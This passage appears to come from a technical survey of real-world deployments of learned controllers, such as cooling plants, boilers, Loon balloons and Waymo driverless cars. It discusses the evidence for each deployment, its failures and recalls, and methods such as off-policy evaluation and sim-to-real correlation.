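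Invariance tests can also fail when the same controller produced both a summer log and a winter log. The temperature alone then predicts the next temperature equally well in both logs, and so does the fan speed alone. The method of Peters and colleagues returns only features that belong to every set that passes the test, so it returns nothing. Changing the controller between seasons helps. If it used $u_t=0.4x_t$ in winter, that log would follow $x_{t+1}=0.7x_t+w_t$, and only the true coefficients would fit both seasons. In real logs, the current temperature usually doesn't fully determine the fan speed, because PID controllers also respond to past errors and operators occasionally move a setpoint.

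In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict energy use from the logs of cooling systems at two sites. Fixed rules had controlled these systems and many settings had never changed, so the network learned to predict energy use accurately on these logs without using the actions at all. The team discovered this by changing one action in a record and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers (machines that cool water) uses more energy than running one when the cooling load is low and less when it is high, but early versions of the network predicted no difference.

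The team then restricted each prediction to the inputs that mattered for it. They accepted that this sometimes raised the error on recorded data because the network predicted the effects of actions more realistically. The network still misjudged the effect of some pumps. The team finally discarded the old logs and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although the old logs were about ten times as large.

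### A few hours of cautious exploration

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, collected informative data deliberately. They worked on a large data centre where dozens of air-handling units blow air past pipes of cold water. Their controller set the fan speed and water valve of every unit each 30 seconds. For the first three hours, each setting followed a random walk:

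$$u[t+1]=\max\big(u_{\min},\,\min(u_{\max},\,u[t]+v)\big),\qquad v\sim\text{Uniform}(-\Delta,\Delta)$$

The limits $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ came from past operation, and $\Delta$ capped the change per step to protect the hardware. The team fitted a linear model to the results and simplified it using the building's layout, so that each sensor depended only on nearby units and similar positions shared coefficients. Every 30 seconds, the controller searched for the cheapest sequence of settings according to the model and applied the first one. This method, called model-predictive control, limits the damage from model errors because each search starts from fresh measurements.

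To measure the value of exploration, Lazic and colleagues ran the controller for about a day with each of three models. When temperatures and pressures were near their targets, the average cost of power and water was 110 units with the model fitted to three hours of exploration data. It was 118 with a model fitted to a week of PID logs, which contained 56 times as much data, and 140 with a model fitted to three hours of data from a controller that always took the action it currently estimated to be best. Both three-hour datasets covered a wider range of actions than the PID logs, so a wider range alone didn't make the data more useful.

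They also compared a day of learned control with a week of PID control, again using only periods near the targets:

| Cooling water | Server load | PID cost | Learned controller's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All | All | 142.2 | 116.7 |

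Overall, the learned controller did 18 per cent better than the PID controllers on its own objective, but saved only 6 per cent in money. The saving rose to about 9 per cent when it regulated the air in front of the servers instead of the air leaving the cooling units. When the water was cool and the load was low, the PID controllers were cheaper. The trial was too short to test slow changes in the plant, and Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that drift and rare conditions might require the controller to explore again.

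### Three months in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, ran longer trials. One site was a chiller plant for a university campus. The other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller could change 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers in use. Every five minutes it went through these steps:

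1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed limits.
2. For each combination, ten networks predicted energy use over the next 15 minutes, as well as the readings that 24 further limits applied to.
3. It discarded any combination whose predicted readings, with a margin for disagreement among the networks, would break a limit.
4. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement. In 5 per cent of decisions it instead favoured promising combinations on which the networks disagreed.

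The penalty is a form of the pessimism described earlier, and the occasional exploration added variation that the old logs lacked. Hand-written rules set the number of chillers running, because a chiller had to stay on or off for at least two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

If no combination remained, or a reading went past a limit by more than a set tolerance, control returned to the building's existing rules. Staff at either company could also turn off the learned controller, and an operator then had to turn it back on by hand.

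The learned controller and the existing rules alternated daily for three months, so both faced similar weather and equally worn equipment. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and it broke the limits about as often as the existing rules did. Trane had tuned those rules beforehand, which made the comparison fairly demanding.

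Luo and colleagues found larger savings in cool weather and at low load, and suggest this is because equipment near full capacity leaves the controller fewer choices. In Lazic and colleagues' data centre, the learned controller had its largest advantage at high load, so neither pattern holds in general.

The program retrained the networks every day on new data, so the trials tested continued learning during operation rather than zero-shot transfer. Savings grew over time at one site, but this could reflect more data, software fixes or autumn weather. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the work as two field experiments rather than a long-term deployment.

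### Offline learning with a symmetry condition

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on existing logs, without trying out actions on the plant. They worked in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China, with 20 months of logs from one and 15 from the other. PID controllers had been running the cooling, so the logs covered only a narrow range of fan speeds and valve openings. To compensate, they built physical assumptions into the model.

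One assumption concerns layout. The model is a network of nodes for sensors and cooling units, with links only between neighbours. Another is based on time-reversal symmetry, the property that many physical laws keep their form when time runs backwards. The model compresses the sensor readings into a state $z$ and the settings into $a$. A function $f$ predicts the change from the present state to the next, and a function $g$ starts from the next state and predicts the change back. Training penalises

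$$\ell=\left\|f(z,a)+g\big(z+f(z,a),\,a\big)\right\|^2$$

This is zero when a step forward followed by a step back returns to the starting point.

The condition can hold for cooling even though heat doesn't flow back from cold air to hot servers. If a room loses half its excess heat $z$ at each step, the change is $f(z)=-0.5z$. The function $g(z')=z'$ reverses that step exactly, so the penalty is zero. The condition requires only that two separately learned functions agree, which rules out many models that would fit a small log by accident.

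The same penalty also guides the policy, which training chooses to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\|\pi(s)-a\|^2-\ell(s,\pi(s))\right]$$

The second term keeps the policy near the logged actions. The third discourages actions for which the forward and backward predictions disagree, as they may when the log contains nothing similar. An unlogged action can still score well if the two predictions agree, so the policy has somewhat more freedom than if it only had to stay close to the log. The predictions can agree and still be wrong, because both functions were trained on the same data.

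The data-centre operator at first let the policy control only four cooling units per room and left the other six or seven under PID control. After successful trials, it let the policy control six, then all of them. The program also averaged each command with the previous four, so a change took 20 minutes to reach full strength. The researchers report that over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the air in front of the servers never exceeded its limit of 25 °C, and the cooling units used 14 to 21 per cent less energy per unit of server energy.

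The autumn savings within that range match a comparison with PID operation on a single day in May. Two two-week trials provide better evidence. The policy ran four units from 17 June to 1 July, PID controllers ran them for the next two weeks, and cooling used less energy under the policy at every server load. The percentage also covers only the units in the server room. In the smaller room, the largest saving was about 5 kW, while the servers drew about 580 kW. The policy saved energy by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly, which might have shifted work to the chillers. In two before-and-after checks, the water temperature and pump speed stayed about the same, which suggests any such shift was small.

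In a small room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, removing the symmetry condition raised energy use at both low and high load in six-hour runs. Conservative Q-learning, trained on the same logs, let the air get too warm, so pessimism alone didn't guarantee safe operation. The experiment supports the value of the condition, but the room's logs were more varied than those of the commercial data centre.

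### Boilers and a distillation column

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied learned control to coal-fired boilers with 30 to 50 adjustable settings, such as valve positions and air flows. It used one to two years of logs from each unit to train a network to simulate the boiler, then trained a control policy on both the real records and the network's predictions. The method discarded predictions that changed greatly after a small change in the input, and reduced the reward for situations that were rare in the logs. Four Chinese power stations installed the system.

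The policy displayed recommended boiler settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. In tests of one to two hours, the maximum gains in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points, the largest being from 93.34 to 93.99 per cent. The DeepThermal team estimates that a half-point gain would save a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

These tests are weak evidence for gains of that size. Each compared the best value reached in about an hour with the starting value. A fluctuating boiler would often show some increase by this measure even if nobody changed anything, and operators who know a test is under way may pay closer attention. Alternating days, as in the commercial buildings, would have dealt with the first problem.

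The longest continuous operation reported for any of these controllers is at a Japanese chemical plant that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the controller's reinforcement learning method, which needs only a limited number of learning trials, according to Yokogawa (2022). The controller, which operates two valves, ran a distillation column for 35 days in early 2022. After almost a year of further operation, Yokogawa (2023) and the plant's owner announced that they would adopt it permanently. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that it remains in use.

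The controller ran the column for a year, through every season and through changes in temperature, feed composition and heat. This is therefore one of the better candidates for evidence of durable control. Yokogawa claims a 40 per cent reduction in steam use, but the comparison is with manual control, which is easier to beat than a well-tuned automatic controller. The press has not independently verified the result. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* attributes the test's conclusions to Yokogawa and JSR, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The plant kept the controller, which is some evidence that it works, since a plant would have little reason to keep one that spoiled its product.

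### A heating network that fell short of its simulation

Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) describe a less successful transfer in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*. They trained a policy in a simulator and ran it on the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has two gas engines that produce heat and electricity, a boiler and a heat store. The policy was meant to supply heat at low cost, partly by running the engines when electricity prices were high. It kept the system stable but performed significantly worse than in simulation.

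The team had calibrated the simulator with real data. In a two-day check, its electricity and gas totals were within 6 and 5 per cent of the measured totals, respectively. But totals can be accurate even when the timing is wrong, and timing matters when prices change during the day. Several calibrated parameters had also reached the limits of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the equations or measurements contained errors that no permitted value could correct.

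Lademann and colleagues chose this network partly because the weather hardly affects it, so a change of season is unlikely to explain the loss. The policy also had little room to make dangerous mistakes. Every three minutes, it chose one of three options for each of four devices, and a gas engine had to run for at least three hours once started. If the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range, the factory's rule-based controller took over until the temperature returned to that range. They point out that these restrictions also limit the possible savings.

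### Simulator and records in fusion research

Fusion researchers have trained controllers both in simulation and on logged data, so the two approaches can be compared within one field. In a tokamak, magnetic coils hold a hot plasma inside a ring-shaped vessel. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Degrave and colleagues trained policies in a physics simulator and ran them without further training on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller started each plasma, then a policy took over and commanded 19 coils 10,000 times per second. The policies produced several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

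In *Avoiding Fusion Plasma Tearing Instability with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Seo and colleagues (2024) addressed an instability that is much harder to simulate. They trained a network on records from the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict the instability, then trained a policy using those predictions. The policy adjusted the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma, while existing controllers operated the coils.

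The first team could practise unusual shapes in a simulator without first making them on the machine, because the equations for a plasma's magnetic shape are well understood. The second team could include an effect that no simulator modelled both quickly and accurately, but their predictions were reliable only near the conditions of earlier experiments. Neither study tested slow drift within a run, because a plasma in these machines lasts only seconds.

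### How a plant changes after training

Several of these teams describe changes that a controller must survive in longer service:

| Change | Typical course | Effect on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons | Gradual, repeated every year | Different loads, and in some plants a winter mode with different available actions |
| Fouling, such as scale in a heat exchanger | Gradual over months or years, then reversed by cleaning | The same command cools less, then suddenly more |
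| Sensor drift | Gradual, then a jump at recalibration or replacement | The same reading means a different temperature |
| New equipment | Sudden | Different dynamics and sometimes new actions |
| Revised control software or operator habits | Sudden | Commands take effect differently, or old and new logs disagree |
| New energy prices | Sudden | A different task |

A controller's adaptation to a fault can cause problems once the fault is repaired. At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor, whose reading had to stay below 45 °F. The learned controller compensated by setting the chiller to 47 °F. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would deliver water at 47 °F, above the limit, until retraining or the fallback corrected it.

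Retraining doesn't remove such errors at once. Suppose a plant has 100 days of records when somebody cleans its heat exchanger. A week later, only 7 of the 107 days describe the clean exchanger, so a model trained on all of them mostly describes the dirty one. Discarding old records solves that problem but may remove the only data from last summer. The DeepThermal team left out very old logs because equipment had changed, and designed the system for retraining every few months.

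Cleaning and recalibration dates could also supply the environment labels that invariance methods need. Maintenance records may therefore be as useful to a developer as more months of sensor data.

### Action limits, fallbacks and missing failures

A plant's safety record depends on the policy, limits, lower-level controllers and staff together. The table shows how much protection the policies had.

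| Trial | Limits on the policy | What else could keep control | Main changes during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazic and colleagues | Safe range and maximum step for each setting | No fallback described | Server load and water temperature |
| Luo and colleagues | 59 limits on settings, 24 on predicted readings | Existing rules and staff | Weather, load, revised control software |
| Zhan and colleagues, cooling | Averaged commands; at first only four units per room | PID control of the other units at first | Server load, different months |
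| Zhan and colleagues, boilers | Recommendations only | Operators | Load differed between tests of one to two hours |
| Lademann and colleagues | Three options per device, minimum running time | Rule-based controller | Heat demand and prices |

These protections also reduce the shift that the policy faces, because a policy restricted to settings near those in the log mostly visits states near those in the log. The restriction does nothing about changes from other causes, such as a fouled heat exchanger or a hot summer. A year of success within narrow limits is therefore some evidence that the policy is robust to such changes, but hardly any evidence that it could handle unfamiliar states that its own actions create.

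Energy savings are harder to attribute to the protections, because a fallback can prevent overheating but can't make a controller use less energy than the fallback would. The savings in the two commercial buildings show that the learned controller chose better settings than the existing rules, but it was retrained daily and might not have kept doing so otherwise.

Luo and colleagues describe the fallback taking over but don't report how often it did, so a reader can't separate the policy's performance from the effect of its protections. A long run without violations is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk in each hour were independent, 2,000 hours without a violation would be consistent with a risk of up to 0.15 per cent per hour, or about 13 violations a year. Hours in the same room under similar loads aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

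This literature includes almost no failed or abandoned trials. The Darmstadt study is the closest to a negative report, and it comes from a university, which has less reason than a vendor to hide a disappointing result. Even accurate measurements can mislead if only successes are published. If twenty plants tried a controller that saved nothing, and random error in the measured savings had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of the twenty would on average appear to save about 9 per cent.

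The size of a trial can also bias its result. According to *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026), trials of heating and cooling control in part of a building often overstate the controller's savings. One possible reason is that heat flows between rooms, so a controller can appear to save energy in its own rooms while equipment serving neighboring rooms works harder. Measuring the whole building and publishing abandoned plant trials would make the reported savings easier to trust.

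## Balloons and road vehicles in open service

Plant operators can hold many conditions steady, but companies that fly balloons or run taxis cannot control weather or traffic. Public records describe learned systems working in these conditions at two businesses owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Loon flew balloons that provided internet access from the stratosphere, and Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities.

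### Steering with the wind

A Loon balloon floated about twice as high as a passenger jet flies and could not propel itself sideways. It could steer only by pumping air in to sink or out to rise, to reach a height where the wind blew in a useful direction. Its task was to stay within 50 km of a ground station. The pump ran on solar power by day and on batteries at night, so a balloon that manoeuvred too much in the evening had little power left before dawn.

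Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, trained a balloon controller in Loon's simulator. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the training took tens of millions of simulated flight hours. According to Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020), the team added random noise to the wind speeds and directions in historical weather observations. This noise served as domain randomisation, because a controller that relied on every forecast would have done badly in training.

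The balloon measures the wind only where it is and where it has just been. For all other heights it depends on forecasts, which are often wrong. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) describes a public simulator in which each observation combines the forecast with the measured wind and includes a measure of uncertainty. Google released the controller from the Pacific trial with this simulator, so the controller's original observations were probably similar.

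A simple version of the blending uses one measurement. Let $f(h)$ be the forecast wind at height $h$, and let $m$ be the wind measured at the balloon's own height $h_0$. If forecast errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ at both heights and correlation $\rho$ between them, the best linear estimate and its uncertainty are

$$\hat w(h)=f(h)+\rho\,\big(m-f(h_0)\big),\qquad \sigma_{\hat w}=\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

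Suppose $\sigma$ is 4 m/s and the measured wind is 3 m/s stronger than forecast. Just above the balloon, where $\rho$ might be 0.9, the estimate rises by 2.7 m/s and its uncertainty falls to 1.7 m/s. Far above, with $\rho=0.3$, the estimate rises by 0.9 m/s and the uncertainty stays at 3.8 m/s. A controller that receives both the estimate and its uncertainty can learn when a promising wind is reliable enough to justify the power needed to reach it.

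### Thirty-nine days over the Pacific

In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with a learned controller over Peru and a second nearby with StationSeeker, the navigation system its engineers had refined over many years. The learned controller stayed closer to the target throughout, but luck could explain much of the difference between a single pair of flights. The team then ran a 39-day controlled experiment over the equatorial Pacific with a newer version of the controller, which flew a group of balloons for a total of nearly 3,000 hours, or an average of about three balloons at a time.

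The learned controller kept its balloons in range more often than StationSeeker did and used less power. Candido explains that StationSeeker steered straight for the target, often overshot, and had to come back. The learned controller let the balloon drift slowly inside the permitted area and saved power for when the wind carried it out. Loon later adopted the learned controller for normal operations and closed in 2021.

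The Loon flights are good evidence of transfer from simulation. The experimenters did not control the winds, and Loon had picked a location where StationSeeker was known to do very well. Winds near the equator are also hard to forecast, partly because direct measurements are scarce. But balloons near one location share the same weather, so many of the 3,000 flight hours are not independent tests. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites simulations in which success varied considerably with season and region. Bellemare and colleagues also flew the controller at several other locations, and describe it as robust to the natural diversity of stratospheric winds.

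The simulator had also randomised winds and forecast errors. The trial therefore mainly tested a shift that the designers had anticipated, along with whatever their model of the balloon had left out. A separate safety layer limited what the network could do.

The trial also does not establish that the task required learning. Bellemare and colleagues argue that the difficulties of the problem rule out conventional control, but *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that researchers have rarely compared reinforcement learning with other methods on this task. The paper proposes model-predictive control, which Lazic and colleagues used for data-centre cooling, as an alternative.

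### How recorded driving trains and tests a car

A driverless car's software has to find the objects around the car, predict where they will go, and choose a path. Recorded drives can supply training data for all three tasks. For detection, people label the cars and cyclists in the sensor data. Prediction needs no labels, because the recording shows what they did next. For choosing a path, human driving serves as demonstrations, with the risks of compounding errors and causal confusion described earlier. Developers can also write some rules by hand, and they seldom publish which decisions come from rules and which from trained networks.

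Engineers test new software by replaying recorded drives in a simulator. This works until the new software acts differently from the car in the recording. Suppose the recorded car and another car 20 m behind it kept the same steady speed, and the new software brakes at 3 m/s². After 3.7 seconds, the following car drives through the simulated car, although a real driver would have slowed down. Simulators therefore need road users who react, and any error in modelling those reactions adds to the reality gap. Engineers can also edit a recording, for example by adding a pedestrian, but this covers only situations they have thought of.

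### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars already treated dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. During this power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

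Such a delay grows quickly. If staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive, the backlog after ten minutes is 300, and the next car waits five minutes for an answer. A single car may have been able to handle each intersection, but the number of them at once was unfamiliar, a grade-one shift that affected the whole fleet. Any runtime monitor that hands doubtful cases to people is vulnerable to this kind of backlog, because a widespread shift produces many doubtful cases at the same moment.

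Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to park, and brought them back to their depots in stages. It then began sending them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and revised its confirmation procedure. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. It is not publicly known whether a learned component decides when a car requests confirmation, so the incident can't be counted as a failure of a learned policy.

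### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until it has finished loading. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. It gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes.

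The cars had long had a feature that stops them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved. The buses had not changed, but one part of the software had begun to supply different inputs to another part, which then made the wrong choice in a situation it had previously handled.

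Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a software fix so that its vehicles prioritise staying stopped for school buses. The company knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that police counted at least 20 violations. Many companies use trained networks to predict road users' behaviour, but the recall report doesn't state whether the method Waymo changed was learned.

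Waymo cars continued to pass school buses after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a case in Austin on 12 January in which a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The immediate error was human, although the investigators have not explained why the car needed human confirmation.

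In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's observation that most incidents came after the date of the remedy. The correction therefore didn't eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced the rate of violations. The faulty release had been in wide use for about two months, and roughly nine months of school followed the correction. If the cars met the same number of school buses each month, a correction that prevented three quarters of the violations would still leave slightly more of them after that date than before it.

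### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars driving into freeway construction zones is the clearest example of a fault that returned after repairs. In April 2026, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

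NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The software update addressed both causes, made the cars slow down when they might be in such a zone, and reached the whole affected fleet by 29 June. Of the details in these documents, the recognition failure comes closest to identifying a learned component, since recognising objects is a standard use of trained networks. But the report doesn't explain how the recognition works or give the number of the 13 entries that resulted from its failure.

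AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a trade site's summary of a later filing, counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that a Waymo car also tried to get around a police car that was holding back traffic. California's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways. Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed another recall on 19 November, though it had not yet finished a remedy.

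A second recall filed that day concerned police hand signals. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies adds that the car had stopped as ordered, then moved off and hit another vehicle. The order still applied while the officer was out of view, so the car needed memory to make the correct decision. Waymo completed an update on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, the entire driverless fleet.

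### Rates and what they average over

Each of these incidents exposed a weakness that testing before release had failed to find or remove. A large fleet is good at exposing such weaknesses because it drives far enough to meet rare conditions. By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver. Mileage on this scale can also provide useful estimates of how often common events happen, and the company says its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers.

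A crash rate per mile is much less informative about performance in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose that human drivers crash equally often everywhere, and that a driverless fleet crashes half as often as they do on ordinary roads but ten times as often in unusual conditions, which make up 1 per cent of its miles. Its overall crash rate is $0.99\times0.5+0.01\times10=0.595$ of the human rate. The fleet is about 40 per cent safer on average, but its poor performance in unusual conditions can't be seen from the overall rate.

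Measuring that performance requires both the number of failures and the number of times the cars met the condition. Waymo reported 12 citations but not how many stopped school buses its cars encountered. For the power cut, it reported 7,000 crossings but not how many cars got stuck. Some failures are also more likely to be detected than others. The bus in Austin carried cameras that film passing cars, but a car that misreads a temporary sign on an empty road may leave no public record.

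The events are also less independent than those of human drivers, because every car with the same software release shares its faults. All 13 freeway entries in spring 2026 happened on three days. The total mileage also combines many releases, and miles driven before August 2025 are not evidence about the school-bus fault, which did not yet exist. The Pacific trial is easier to interpret because Loon compared its learned controller with an established one on the same task, a comparison that no public record of these driving incidents allows.

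The rates measure the combined performance of the cars and their remote staff. The staff caused the delays in San Francisco and gave the wrong answer in Austin, but they presumably also prevent errors that never become public.

Finally, operators decide where the cars go. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This was a sensible precaution, but flood incidents could later fall even if the cars respond to water no better than before.

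## Predicting and detecting failed transfer

Waymo learned of several weaknesses in its cars from incidents on public roads. Developers would rather find weaknesses before release, or at least have the machine detect a problem early enough to respond. Both are hard when the condition that causes the failure is missing from the logged data, the simulator and the test plan.

### Estimating a policy's return from a log

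Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy $\pi$ would perform, using records made under another policy $\beta$. Importance weighting, the basic method, reweights the records as in the earlier bandit example, but multiplies the ratios over all the steps of a run. For $n$ runs of $H$ steps with returns $R_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a^i_t\mid s^i_t)}{\beta(a^i_t\mid s^i_t)}\right]R_i$$

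This estimate is correct on average if the operators at least sometimes took each action the new policy would take in the same situation, and if the log contains the information they acted on. It needs no model of the plant, because the probabilities of the starting state and of each next state, given the current state and action, are the same under both policies and cancel.

The problem with this estimate is its high variance. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the operators took that action 10 times out of 11. Each matching step multiplies a run's weight by 1.1, and a single mismatch sets the weight to zero. After 100 matching steps the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, but only about one run in 13,800 matches throughout. A log of 1,000 runs has a 93 per cent chance of containing no such run, in which case the estimate is zero. If the log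 contains one, with a return of 50, the estimate is about 690, even if the highest possible return is 100.

Developers can reduce the variance by weighting each reward only by the actions that preceded it, or by replacing the long product with a learned value function. The second method, however, brings back the extrapolation errors of offline reinforcement learning.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the logged environment, as the guarantees for offline learning do. If the dynamics change, the correct weights also include the ratio of new to old next-state probabilities, which can't be estimated from the log.

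### Comparing simulated and real success

A developer choosing between policies mainly needs a simulator to rank them correctly, even if its success rates are wrong. Researchers check this by running several policies both in simulation and on a robot and correlating the two sets of success rates. Pearson's correlation $r$ is 1 when real success rises linearly with simulated success, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Spearman's correlation $\rho$ makes the same comparison using only the policies' ranks.

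Neither measure shows how costly a wrong ranking would be. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the simulator reverses the order of } i \text{ and } j\big]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 50 and 45 per cent of real trials. The MMRV is 0.03 for a simulator that swaps the last two in its ranking and 0.2 for one that swaps the first two, although $\rho$ is 0.5 for both.

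Li and colleagues used these measures to test SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common robot setups. They tuned the simulated arm until replayed commands reproduced the real arm's recorded movements, and placed photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects. For six policies on one robot, $r$ averaged 0.924 and the MMRV 0.056. Ranking the policies by their error on held-out demonstrations worked much worse, with an $r$ of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. However, three of the six policies were the same model at different stages of training, including the beginning, and a wide spread of ability makes a high correlation easier to get.

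SIMPLER also predicted the effect of a change that the team had not yet tried on the real robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base was more sensitive to the colour and texture of the arm than another policy, RT-1-X. When Li and colleagues covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more.

Later tests were less favourable. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a policy that often succeeded at putting a toy eggplant in a sink on the real robot but did very badly at the same task in SIMPLER. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five newer policies and nine tasks. The table gives $r$ for each kind of change.

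| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Instruction | Unseen objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | – | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

SIMPLER's fall from 0.92 to 0.40 is not a direct comparison, because the robot, tasks and policies all changed. The differences within each row are more informative. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real one exactly when instructions were reworded, but had no correlation with it when appearance changed. A simulator that predicts real rankings under one kind of shift can therefore fail to do so under another. These figures are noisy, because each policy had only five real trials per task and kind of change. Fine-tuning the policies on a little data from REALM raised REALM's average $r$ to 0.88.

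*X2Real Technical Report* (X Square Robot, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores on the company's new benchmark, which measure how much of a task the robot completed. The correlation for complete success was 0.74. The company calculated both figures across eight tasks with a single policy of its own, so they indicate whether the same tasks are hard in both settings, but not whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. The policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70 per cent of real trials and in none of the simulated ones. Behaviour can differ even when success rates are similar. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100 per cent of real trials and 80 per cent of simulated ones, but in simulation it needed repeated attempts to pick up the spoon.

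A simulator that agreed with the robot in past tests may not agree with it under a new shift in conditions. Suppose policies A and B succeed in 90 and 80 per cent of trials, both in simulation and on the robot. The gripper pads then wear smooth, which the simulator doesn't model. On the robot, A falls to 40 per cent and B to 70, but the simulated rates stay at 90 and 80. The earlier comparison couldn't have revealed this mismatch, because every trial used new pads.

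### Choosing which real conditions to test

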